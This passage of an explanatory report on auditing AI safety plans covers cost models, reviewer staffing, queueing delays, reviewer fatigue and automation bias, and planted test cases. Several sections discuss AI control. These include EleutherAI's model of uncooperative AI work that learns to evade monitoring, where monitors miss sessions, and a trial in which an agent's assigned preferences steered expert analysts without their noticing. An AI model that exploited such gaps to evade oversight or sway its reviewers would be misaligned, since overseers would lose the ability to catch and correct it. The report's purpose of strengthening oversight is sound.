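Varying one input at a time gives a misleading answer in the three-team example. Cutting only evaluation to its minimum of 35 leaves a total of 105, cutting only red-teaming to its minimum leaves 108, and cutting only alert review leaves 111. None of these totals fits, so the auditor would conclude that no plausible error could make the plan fit. But the plan does fit if any two of the needs are at their minimums, with a total of 93, 96 or 99.

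*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) explains the problem with a cube whose three dimensions are three uncertain inputs. An analyst who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time can reach the faces of the cube but never the corners. The paper makes an exception for linear models, where the effects of the inputs add up. The total number of specialists is linear, but whether the plan fits is not, because the answer switches from no to yes at 100. The cases that fit are all in one corner of the cube.

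Kozlova and Yeomans describe Monte Carlo filtering, a method suited to pass-or-fail results. It draws thousands of random combinations of inputs, sorts them into those that pass and those that fail, and compares the inputs in the two groups. With independent errors, the passing cases in the three-team example need an average of 39 people for evaluation, 32 for red-teaming and 25 for alert review, compared with 50, 40 and 30 overall. The average for evaluation differs most, even relative to the width of its range, so the auditor should look for better data on evaluation staffing first.

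The developer also needs to know what would make the plan work. Researchers in optimization call the answer a counterfactual explanation. In an example from *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026), residents ask why a planning model placed no facility in their district, and learn that it would have if the district's population were 10 percent higher. Such answers can be very hard to calculate when decisions can't be fractional, such as whether to open a facility, but simple arithmetic is enough for the three teams.

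| Change that would make the plan fit | From | To | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three needs fall in proportion | 120 | 100 | one sixth less |
| Evaluation needs fewer people | 50 | 30 | 40 percent less |
| Red-teaming needs fewer people | 40 | 20 | 50 percent less |
| Alert review needs fewer people | 30 | 10 | 67 percent less |
| The developer has more specialists | 100 | 120 | 20 percent more |

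The table gives people claims they can dispute, which a bare "fail" would hide. For example, saving a sixth of the work in every team means that each specialist gets through 20 percent more work than before. A manager who believes that better tools will achieve this can point to a trial, and a sceptic can ask whether specialists really get that much more done.

Reporting only that a plan passes can also mislead. With 125 specialists, the plan would pass, but it would fail again if the needs rose by just over 4 percent. The auditor should report that margin and say which of the inputs behind it are guesses.

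Some repairs move the conflict to another resource. If the red team started after the evaluators had finished, the developer would never need more than 80 specialists at once, and the staffing problem would disappear. But the release would have to wait for both teams in turn, so the auditor would need to retest the plan with the longer schedule.

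## Existing cost models for AI safety and oversight

An auditor who has to guess most of a plan's numbers should first check existing estimates. Economists, consultants and AI researchers have modelled what safety rules cost, how much society should spend on AI risk, and how much human checking AI agents need. Their figures and formulas are useful to an audit, but most of the models don't limit staff, compute or time, so an auditor can't use them to show that a plan is impossible.

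### Pricing the EU's AI rules

The most detailed bottom-up model comes from a study that the European Commission paid for before it proposed its AI Act in 2021. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo et al., 2021) estimated what companies would spend on complying. It used the Standard Cost Model, which governments use to estimate the cost of legal duties. The analyst breaks each duty into activities, such as checking data or holding a meeting, estimates how many minutes each one takes, and multiplies that time by an hourly wage. The study took its standard times from the German government and used an hourly wage of €32, the EU average for the information and communication sector.

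The researchers applied this to a hypothetical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

| Duty | Staff time at €32 an hour | Extra staff and purchases | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
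| Total | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The total is about 17 percent of the system's price. Industry experts told the researchers that €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the wage would raise the total to 31 percent of the price.

Most of the cost of human oversight is €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's time, or 200 hours a year at €32 an hour. If each case takes fifteen minutes, as in the 42-reviewer example, one person could examine 800 cases a year, or about two a day. The study scales costs with a system's price, so a €340,000 system counts as two units and gets twice the oversight. The allowance is the same whether the system makes a hundred decisions a day or a million.

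Renda and colleagues acknowledged that this part of the estimate was uncertain because they didn't know what kind of oversight regulators would consider meaningful, or how many existing systems lacked it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* for the proposed law lists the time users of AI systems spend on oversight as a separate yearly cost.

### The dispute over the total

To estimate the cost to the whole economy, the researchers divided expected spending on AI by the price of one unit and multiplied by the yearly cost of compliance:

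total cost = (spending on AI ÷ €170,000) × €29,277

The higher of two market forecasts gives a cost of €11.4 billion for the EU in 2025, but this includes the cost of every duty for every AI system. Subtracting work that companies would do anyway leaves €7.3 billion. The estimate then assumes that only 10 percent of AI systems would count as high-risk and have to meet the main requirements, which reduces the cost to €726 million. The lower market forecast gives €347 million.

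Mueller publicized a much larger number in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and cited the Commission's own assessment as his starting point. The study's higher figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion before either deduction and €2.4 billion after both.

CEPS, the think tank that led the original study, published a correction called *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). It objected that the main requirements applied only to high-risk systems, and that companies already did some of the required work. It also disputed a claim that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. The study had estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting up a quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how it develops products) and €71,400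 a year maintaining it. CEPS suspected that Mueller had added €330,000 and €71,400, and pointed out that only a company with no such system would pay the full amount.

ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports Mueller's defence that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems regulators would classify as high-risk. He had a point, because the 10 percent was an assumption and Renda and colleagues wrote that the real share was unknown. But even if a third of all AI systems were high-risk, the study's higher figure for 2025 would be €2.4 billion, or €3.8 billion without the deduction for existing work, compared with Mueller's estimate of €10.9 billion for that year.

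The two five-year totals differ by a factor of 13. The number of systems covered accounts for a factor of 10, and the work that companies already do accounts for the remaining 1.3. An auditor who uses the study's unit costs should therefore be most careful about the number of systems to multiply them by.

The formula adds up costs without comparing them with supply, so it can't reveal a contradiction. For certification, the study estimated that an outside body would spend about 50 hours assessing one €170,000 unit, and its higher forecast implies about 39,000 high-risk units in 2025. If all of them needed outside certification, the work would take almost two million hours, or roughly 1,000 assessors working full-time for a year. The model includes the cost of those hours but not the number of qualified assessors, which an auditor would also need to know.

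Other researchers have extended this kind of estimate. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes a study that adapts the cost model to small firms, and *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a preliminary estimate for providers of general-purpose models. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance*, written for the UK government, models how regulatory costs would affect firms' revenues.

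### How much safety is worth paying for

A top-down model can start from the value of avoiding a catastrophe, without listing any safety measures. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asked what share of income people should give up to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. In his model, they should keep spending until another dollar on safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of ordinary consumption. This leads to the formula

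s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the probability of extinction. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which δ falls when spending rises by 1 percent. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or around 180 times the average American's annual consumption. With a 1 percent risk and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

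The full model gives a much higher baseline of 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Most of the difference comes from η, which is about 0.28 in the baseline solution. For that baseline, Jones assumes that spending could eliminate at most half the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the total risk. If spending is much less effective than this, the optimal amount can fall to zero.

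He therefore ran the model 10 million times with different input values. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent was worthwhile in 65 percent of the runs, while in 33 percent the best amount was nothing, because the risk was small or spending did too little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The main version of the model gives no weight to future generations, so the result doesn't depend on concern for them.

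Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. If a safety specialist cost $500,000 a year, that sum would pay for 620,000 of them. The only limited resource in the model is income, so its result doesn't depend on whether that many specialists exist. If they didn't, much of the money would go to higher wages, and η would be lower than assumed. Whether a safety programme is worth its cost depends partly on whether enough specialists are available to carry it out.

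Gan's model of compute allocation and Redwood Research's work on safety budgets are closer to the choices a single developer faces.

### A race between monitoring and evasion

In 2026, the research organisation EleutherAI published a model of whether people can keep control as AI does more of the work of building AI. It divides that work into two pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct later systems. Uncooperative work is behaviour that a sufficiently good later audit would flag and that tends to reproduce itself in later systems. The model classifies tasks rather than whole systems, so a single AI system can do both.

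New uncooperative work comes either from cooperative work that produces it by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, or from existing uncooperative work. Developers reduce both by finding and fixing problems, so the model also tracks three stocks: problems found but not fixed, problems fixed, and ways for misbehaviour to escape notice. The third stock grows as AI systems become more complicated and as uncooperative systems learn to evade monitoring.

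Once AI does nearly all the development work, the uncooperative share u settles where it equals the uncooperative share of new work:

u = (1 − f) × [k × (1 − u) + u] ÷ F

Here f is the share of misbehaviour that developers have fixed, k is the leakage rate, and F is total new work minus what the fixes destroy. With the central leakage rate of 6.2 percent, the equations balance when u is 25 percent. Then f is about 19 percent, F is about 0.96, and the right-hand side is 0.81 × (0.0465 + 0.25) ÷ 0.96, or 0.25.

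The starting share is 5 percent, which EleutherAI calculated from an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5 percent and a guess that developers notice half of what happens. People now do most AI development, so uncooperative AI has little influence on the next generation, but the share rises as AI does more of the work. In the central case, it passes 10 percent when AI does ten times as much development work as people. The researchers treat 10 percent as the threshold for high risk, though they acknowledge that this is somewhat arbitrary.

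Any one of these changes would keep the share below 10 percent in the long run:

| Change | Central value | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less leakage from AI work | 6.2 percent | about 3 percent |
| Uncooperative work reproduces less effectively than cooperative work | equally effective | about 30 percent less |
| More monitoring, relative to spending on AI development | present level | about 3 times as much |
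| Faster fixing of known problems | present rate | about 6 times as fast |

Fixing problems faster has diminishing returns. Even extremely high fix rates reduce the share only to about 8 percent, because developers can't fix problems they haven't found.

The researchers describe the inputs as weakly supported. They have no strong reason for assuming that evasion is twice as effective as monitoring, and say the ratio could be 10. They treat all observed misbehaviour as self-reproducing, although most of it isn't today. If only a tenth of it were self-reproducing, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5 percent. They also hold rates such as leakage constant and don't trust the model once uncooperative work becomes a large part of the total. The 25 percent figure is therefore better evidence about which measurements matter than about what will happen.

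A weakness that matters more for an audit is that fixes in the model never hit cooperative work by mistake, so false alarms waste nobody's time. EleutherAI says this makes the model poorly suited to estimating what control measures cost. The model also has no budget against which to check the threefold increase in monitoring. If that increase applied to the 20 percent of compute that Constantin reported for OpenAI's monitoring, monitoring would take 60 percent. But monitoring in the model also includes audits and the development of better methods, so an auditor would have to estimate their cost separately.

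The model could still show that a plan's measures are too weak for its goal. For example, the central case would contradict a developer's promise to keep uncooperative work below 10 percent by only doubling present monitoring.

### The cost of asking a person

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, modelled something much smaller: the individual decisions an AI agent makes in a company's routine work. Their rule sends a decision to a person in any of three situations. The company's records may contain too few similar cases, past practice may vary too much to show what to do next, or a lot of money may be at stake. The expected cost of a case is

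cost per case = (AI cost per decision × decisions per case) + (human cost − AI cost) × decisions sent to a person

Suppose a case has six decisions, each costing $0.10 if the AI makes it and $5 if a person does. If a rule sends one decision in ten to a person, people make an average of 0.6 decisions per case, which costs $3. The AI makes the other 5.4 for $0.54, so the total is $3.54 per case.

The choice of threshold can matter more than either price. In a multinational company's purchasing records of 251,734 cases, 1.65 percent of decisions were of a kind that appeared fewer than 50 times, and 12.5 percent were of a kind that appeared fewer than 1,000 times. If the company sent all such rare decisions to people, raising the threshold from 50 to 1,000 would give them more than seven times as much work.

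Sending fewer decisions to people saves money but lets more AI errors through, so Pal and Bhattacharya add a penalty for each expected error. But their measure of safe completion counts every decision sent to a person as correct, so an overloaded reviewer who approves everything would look as safe as a careful one. They also judge the AI's choices by whether those choices match what happened next in the records, which may not have been the right decision.

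The formula doesn't limit the number of reviewers, but an auditor could easily add a limit. At 10,000 cases a day, the example above sends 6,000 decisions to people. If each decision takes fifteen minutes to review, the company needs 1,500 hours of review a day, or 250 reviewers reading for six hours each. A company with 100 reviewers couldn't complete all the reviews, even if it could afford them.

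### When tasks get longer

The same formula charges a fixed amount for each decision sent to a person. But checking a week of an agent's work takes longer than checking an hour of it, and someone has to check the failed attempts too. An agent that succeeds with probability p needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average. If a task would take a person t hours, and checking an attempt takes a fraction r of that time, then

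review hours per completed task = r × t ÷ p

An agent saves human time only if its success rate, p, is greater than r, the time it takes to check the agent's work divided by the time it takes to do the task by hand. If checking takes a fifth as long as the task, the agent must succeed more than one time in five, even if its compute is free.

Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, but it isn't clear how quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate, so that an agent that completes half of its 40-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its 80-hour tasks. Gus Hamilton reanalysed the same data, from the evaluation group METR, and found that a failure rate that falls as the agent gets further into a task fits about as well. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right. One formula covers both possibilities:

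p = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k)

Here h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and Hamilton estimated a k of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models in his data. The results below use an h of 40 hours, a k of 0.7 for the falling rate and an r of 20 percent.

| Task length | Success, constant failure rate | Review hours per completed task | Success, falling failure rate | Review hours per completed task |
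|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 50 percent | 16 | 50 percent | 16 |
| 80 hours | 25 percent | 64 | 32 percent | 49 |
| 160 hours | 6 percent | 512 | 16 percent | 199 |

Doubling the length of a task from 40 to 80 hours at least triples the review time. For a 160-hour task, checking the agent's work takes longer than doing the task, whether the failure rate is constant or falling. The break-even task length is 2.3 times h with a constant failure rate and 3.3 times h with a falling one. These multiples are more useful than the hours in the table because h has been rising quickly as models improve.

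The calculation probably overstates the work in some fields, because it assumes that a person fully checks every attempt and that the agent starts over after a failure. Software tests can reject many bad attempts before anyone reads them, and an agent can often repair part of its work. The calculation is also optimistic in assuming that reviewers always recognise success. Both columns of success rates rest on few measurements of very long tasks, where the two assumptions behind the columns differ most.

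A safety plan that allows a fixed fifteen minutes of review per session could run short of reviewers if tasks got longer, even if the number of sessions stayed the same. Because review time doesn't rise in proportion to task length, an auditor would have to test the plan at several task lengths, just as with flag rates.

### Whether any of them tests a whole plan

None of these models tests whether a developer could keep all the promises in a safety plan at once. EleutherAI comes closest to modelling oversight as a whole system, and says it knows of no earlier quantitative treatment of the race between monitoring and evasion. But its model leaves out the staff, compute and release schedule that different promises have to share. The review formulas are easier to adapt because they already calculate the hours of review needed, which an auditor can compare with the hours available.

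| Model | Main inputs | Output | Limited resources | Can it detect a contradiction in a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues | Minutes per activity, wages, spending on AI | Cost of complying with the law | None | No, unless the auditor adds limits such as assessor hours |
| Jones | Risk, value of life, effectiveness of spending | Share of GDP worth spending | Income | No, because it contains no separate safety measures |
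| EleutherAI | Rates of leakage, reproduction, monitoring and fixing | Uncooperative share of AI work | Human labour, held constant | Partly: it can show that measures are too weak for a goal, but not that they are unaffordable |
| Pal and Bhattacharya | Workflow records, thresholds, cost per decision | Cost per case | None | Only if the auditor adds a limit on reviewers |
| Review time for long tasks | Task length, success rate, checking time | Review hours per completed task | None | Only if the auditor adds a limit on reviewers |

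## Human review as deployment grows

Human review is a good place to start an audit, because the arithmetic is short and OpenAI has published some real volumes. The number of reviewers a company needs is

reviewers = sessions × flag rate × minutes per case ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

Productive minutes are the time one reviewer actually spends on the cases that software flags, over the same period as the sessions.

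### Five months at OpenAI

In March 2026 OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. A language model checks each session within 30 minutes of it ending and sends suspicious ones to people. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that over five months the system covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI's safety and security staff reviewed. Many of these alerts came from red-teaming.

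Those figures don't include the exact number of sessions or the time spent on each alert. This illustration assumes 20 million sessions, 30 minutes per alert, and 100 eight-hour working days in the five months. The flag rate is then one session in 20,000, and the reviews take 500 hours. A full-time employee works 800 hours in that time, so the reviews need less than one full-time employee.

With a flag rate of 1 percent, the same 20 million sessions would produce 200,000 cases and 100,000 hours of review. That would take 125 people if each spent all eight hours of the workday on cases. At six hours a day, as in the earlier example with 42 reviewers, the company would need 167.

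The table shows how many full-time reviewers the company would need at other volumes and flag rates, with the same 30 minutes per case and eight productive hours a day.

| Sessions in five months | One in 20,000 flagged | One in 1,000 flagged | One in 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.6 | 12.5 | 125 |
| 200 million | 6 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 2 billion | 63 | 1,250 | 12,500 |

If usage grows tenfold, the company can keep the same staff only by cutting the flag rate or the time per case by a factor of ten. Time per case is more likely to rise, since agents are taking on longer tasks.

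False alarms largely determine the flag rate when real problems are rare. Suppose 2,000 of the 20 million sessions are harmful, and the monitor catches all of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers then read about 100 harmless cases for every harmful one. The developer can make the monitor less sensitive, which reduces the work but lets more harmful sessions through, or use a better monitor, which takes more compute. A small review team could therefore reflect well-behaved agents, an accurate monitor, or a monitor that misses a lot, and reviewer hours alone aren't enough to tell which.

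Unmonitored sessions don't add to the review hours either. Tarre puts the unmonitored share of OpenAI's traffic at less than 0.1 percent. Out of 20 million sessions, that could still be nearly 20,000, about 20 times the number of alerts.

### Why a busy team falls behind

The staffing formula uses averages, but cases arrive unevenly, so the team may get none in one hour and more than it can handle in another. Reviewers with spare time can clear the extra cases quickly, but if they are already busy nearly all the time, the cases pile up.

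Queueing theory gives the size of this effect. In its simplest model, one reviewer takes cases in order, the cases arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies widely (technically, it follows an exponential distribution). If *s* is the average time per case and ρ is the share of the time the reviewer is busy, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a case is

wait = s × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

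The formula follows from two facts. First, a new case waits for all the cases ahead of it, and each needs *s* on average, so the average wait is *s* times the average number of cases present. That number includes the case under review, which in this model still needs *s* on average however long ago the reviewer started it. Second, by Little's law, the average number of cases present equals the arrival rate times the average time a case stays. A case stays for its wait plus *s* on average, and the arrival rate times *s* is ρ, so wait = ρ × (wait + *s*), which rearranges to the formula.

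The next table applies this to cases that take 30 minutes. The last column uses the standard extension of the model to several reviewers who share a queue.

| Share of time busy | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 30 minutes | under a minute |
| 80 percent | 2 hours | 6 minutes |
| 90 percent | 4.5 hours | 20 minutes |
| 95 percent | 9.5 hours | 50 minutes |
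| 99 percent | 49.5 hours | 4.8 hours |

A larger team can safely run closer to its limit because its reviewers are unlikely to all be stuck on long cases at once. But the wait still rises steeply near that limit. If a team of ten is busy 90 percent of the time and the number of cases grows by 10 percent, the average wait goes from 20 minutes to almost five hours. Real waits would probably be longer, since alerts tend to come in bursts, for instance after a faulty software update.

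Above 100 percent utilization, the wait never stabilizes. The 42 reviewers in the earlier example had 250 hours of work a day and 252 hours to do it, so they were already busy 99 percent of the time. If flagged sessions rose by 5 percent, the work would exceed their available time by 10.5 hours a day. At fifteen minutes per case, the backlog would grow by 42 cases a day, reaching 1,260 after a month. An auditor should therefore fail a plan that only just meets the staffing formula.

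Response times can also require more people than the workload does. The 500 hours of review in the OpenAI illustration are less than one full-time job, but if someone has to be available at all times, the company must cover 168 hours a week with people who each work 40. That takes at least four or five employees, most of whom would have little to do.

The effect of a delay in review depends on what the agent does in the meantime. If it pauses until a person approves an action, a long queue delays useful work. If people review the session after it ends, as at OpenAI, other agents may repeat a mistake before anyone notices it. In either case, managers have reason to keep the queue short, and reviewers can shorten it most quickly by reading less carefully.

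### More cases, worse review

The staffing formula assumes that reviewers perform as well on the two-hundredth case of the day as on the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens if reviewers get tired. He collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately including many hard ones, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a threshold went to a reviewer, and the rest went ahead automatically.

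Turan first set a price on mistakes, with a false alarm costing 1 and a missed action from the "block" group costing 50. On that basis, and ignoring fatigue, the cheapest policy was to send almost everything to the reviewer. He then simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases, *C*, and gets worse after that. The chance of judging case number *n* correctly is

1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never less than 0.2

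With a *C* of 25, the reviewer is right every time up to case 25, 60 percent of the time at case 45, and 20 percent of the time from case 65 on. Turan tried different thresholds to find what share of actions to send for review so that the fewest dangerous ones got through.

| Cases before the reviewer tires (C) | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when all go to review |
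|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 percent | 56 percent | 69 percent |
| 25 | 64 percent | 42 percent | 57 percent |
| 50 | 72 percent | 22 percent | 39 percent |

In every row, the reviewer stops more dangerous actions when reviewing fewer cases. Turan states that this result follows from the fatigue he assumed and that no people took part. The percentages also come from a small set of unusually hard actions, so they aren't estimates for ordinary use.

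The result also depends on having only one reviewer. With a *C* of 25, five reviewers could share the 125 actions without tiring, and in the model they would catch every dangerous one. So the simulation is a reason not to increase the flag rate without adding staff. The staffing formula could easily underestimate the number of reviewers needed. If each approval took a minute, all 125 would take about two hours, and the formula would assign them to one person.

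Evidence from similar work is suggestive but indirect. The opinion piece *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) compares reviewers of AI agents to cybersecurity analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. It reports that 71 percent of these analysts experience burnout. That figure suggests the work is hard to sustain, but it doesn't measure how many real attacks tired analysts miss.

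Experienced users of AI agents take shortcuts too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. These shortcuts complicate the advice to replace guesses with measurements, because a company that timed these developers would learn how long a quick check takes, and a plan built on that number would have enough staff only for quick checks.

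### Equal accuracy, unequal review

The flag rate needed for a given quality also depends on the agent. Agents are usually measured by their accuracy when working alone, but this is a poor guide to how much review they need. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of medical records. In one type of audit, the agent had to determine whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The test procedure accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to human review.

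The overall accuracy is then

accuracy = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

Chatrath and colleagues chose the threshold on one set of cases and tested it on another. To qualify, a system had to meet the target with a statistical margin for luck. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 percent of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was right 72.5 percent. At a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases to qualify, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 percent. A hospital that chose the slightly more accurate system would therefore need about a third more review. Over 10,000 cases, at 30 minutes per review, the difference is 480 hours.

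Two systems with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review, because review helps most when an agent is least confident about the cases it gets wrong. In an invented example, two agents are each right on 725 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers who are right 90 percent of the time examine each agent's 300 least confident cases. For the first agent, those 300 cases contain 150 of its 275 errors. It is therefore right on 575 of the 700 unreviewed cases, and the reviewers get 270 right, for a total accuracy of 84.5 percent. The second agent's confidence is unrelated to its errors, so its total accuracy is only about 78 percent. It would have to send 69 percent of its cases to reviewers to reach 84.5 percent.

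The reviewers' accuracy matters as well. Pal and Bhattacharya count every decision that reached a person as correct. Chatrath and colleagues make the reviewers' accuracy an explicit input, which an evaluator can measure or assume, and calculate the lowest accuracy at which the system still qualifies. In the invented example, the first agent meets an 80 percent target if its reviewers are right at least 75 percent of the time. An auditor can check whether they are. Reviewers could do worse than expected because the cases that reach them are the difficult ones.

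These figures don't transfer directly to safety monitoring. The medical agents were wrong in more than a quarter of cases, while OpenAI's monitor flagged perhaps one session in 20,000. A target of 76 percent also allows almost one verdict in four to be wrong, which would be far too many if each error let through a dangerous action.

### Reviewers who follow the agent

A reviewer with enough time may still not reach an independent judgement. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomized trial at Anthropic with 50 professionals trained in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each analyst used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end a farm advisory programme.

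*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four decisions the analysts made that each had two reasonable answers. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued for that option honestly, and the analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. The coin flip therefore changed the probability of choosing a given option from 14 to 86 percent. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, in 39 percent of decisions the analysts neither took a position beforehand nor asked about alternatives. But when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60 percent of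 the time.

The agent's preference for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The four earlier decisions mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations from only the options the agent had favoured in those decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right in 61 percent of cases.

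The analysts' accounts showed little of this influence. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. If a company asked its reviewers whether they had made up their own minds, their answers would probably be unreliable.

The trial has clear limits as evidence about safety review. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial doesn't show that people would overlook an obvious violation. The analysts were new to farming, and KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The researchers had also instructed the agent to take sides, but ordinary agents have preferences too. Without assigned preferences, the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs.

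Working with the agent also had benefits. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55 percent of the analyses done without AI by a small comparison group had serious flaws, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. A safety team that gave its reviewers an AI assistant might therefore handle more cases and make fewer technical errors, but its judgements might also become less independent.

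A plan that relies on a second reviewer is weaker if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses 20 percent of harmful cases and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent get past both. If both rely on the same AI summary and it misleads them in the same way, 20 percent could still get past both, even though this takes twice as many hours as a single review.

The researchers propose that agents present the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before giving their own. Either would make reviews longer. If it added ten minutes to a 30-minute case, the number of full-time reviewers needed at a flag rate of 1 percent would rise from 125 to 167.

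### Sorting, load limits and planted cases

Developers can reduce the review load by sending people only the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and having people review actions that are irreversible, unusual or high-impact. Srikumar and Nguyen also want companies to base monitoring on risk, and complain that it now tends to depend on engineering budgets.

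Sorting alone may not reduce the work of human review enough. Cosmic, a software vendor, cites a finding that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions appear to be irreversible. If people had to review 0.8 percent of 20 million sessions because they included an irreversible action, that would be 160,000 cases, enough work for 100 full-time staff. The share of sessions could well be higher than 0.8 percent, since one session can contain many actions.

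Someone also has to decide what counts as low risk. Turan had a language model label his 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. These opinions were simulated, but they differed widely. The cautious reviewer considered 45 actions safe, which would leave 80 for people to review, while the pragmatic one considered 87 safe, which would leave 38.

A company can review a random sample of the low-risk sessions to find out what the sorting misses, but finding rare problems requires large samples. Reviewers would need to read about 30,000 sessions to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects one session in 10,000. At 30 minutes each, that is 15,000 hours, or five months of work for 19 people.

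Load limits address fatigue more directly. Reid and colleagues advise companies to set the highest workload a reviewer can sustain for each level of risk. If the work exceeds it, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. An auditor can include the limit by calculating the staff needed in two ways and using the larger number:

- hours of review ÷ productive hours per reviewer
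- number of cases ÷ maximum cases per reviewer

At a flag rate of 1 percent, the 20 million sessions produce 2,000 cases per working day. A reviewer with six productive hours a day has time for 12 cases, so the company needs 167 reviewers. Limiting each reviewer to eight cases a day raises that to 250.

If the company can't hire them, the limit applies to the agents instead:

maximum sessions per day = reviewers × maximum cases per reviewer ÷ flag rate

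With 20 reviewers each handling 12 cases a day and a flag rate of 1 percent, the company can run 24,000 sessions a day and still review every flagged one, compared with the 200,000 sessions in the illustration. It would have to give up 88 percent of its usage or leave most flagged sessions unreviewed. A plan that promises a load limit without saying which of these would happen leaves that choice open.

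Nobody has established the right limit for reviewing AI agents. Reid and colleagues recommend setting one but give no figure, and Turan's values of 10, 25 and 50 are assumptions. Until someone measures the right limit, an auditor should test a plan at several.

A company can measure how reliably its reviewers catch failures by planting examples of known failures in their queue and counting how many they catch. Ordinary records can't provide this information. For example, the blogger mvidmar reports that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission. Those users may have been careless, or they may have checked carefully and found that 93 percent of the requests were harmless.

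Testing reviewers with planted cases adds little work for a large team. If reviewers catch about 80 percent of planted cases, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 cases. Reviewing them takes 125 hours, plus the time to write them. The reviewing alone adds about 0.1 percent to the workload of a team that does 100,000 hours of review, but 25 percent for a team that does only 500. Testing each reviewer that precisely would be impractical, since 250 cases would take one person about 21 days at 12 cases a day.

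Planted cases mainly reveal whether reviewers catch the kinds of failure the company already knows about. Within that limit, Reid and colleagues suggest a useful comparison between what reviewers catch under their normal workload and what careful examiners find with enough time. A company could repeat the test at different workloads to replace Turan's assumed fatigue curve with a measured one, then use that curve to set its workload limit.

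## The compute and time needed for evaluations

Reviewers check what AI agents do in use, but the developer also has to test the model before release, which takes mostly compute and calendar time. Recent published costs for a single set of tests range from about $130 to about $160,000, so a promise to "evaluate models before release" can't be priced until someone specifies the tests.

### What goes into the bill

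The compute cost of an evaluation is

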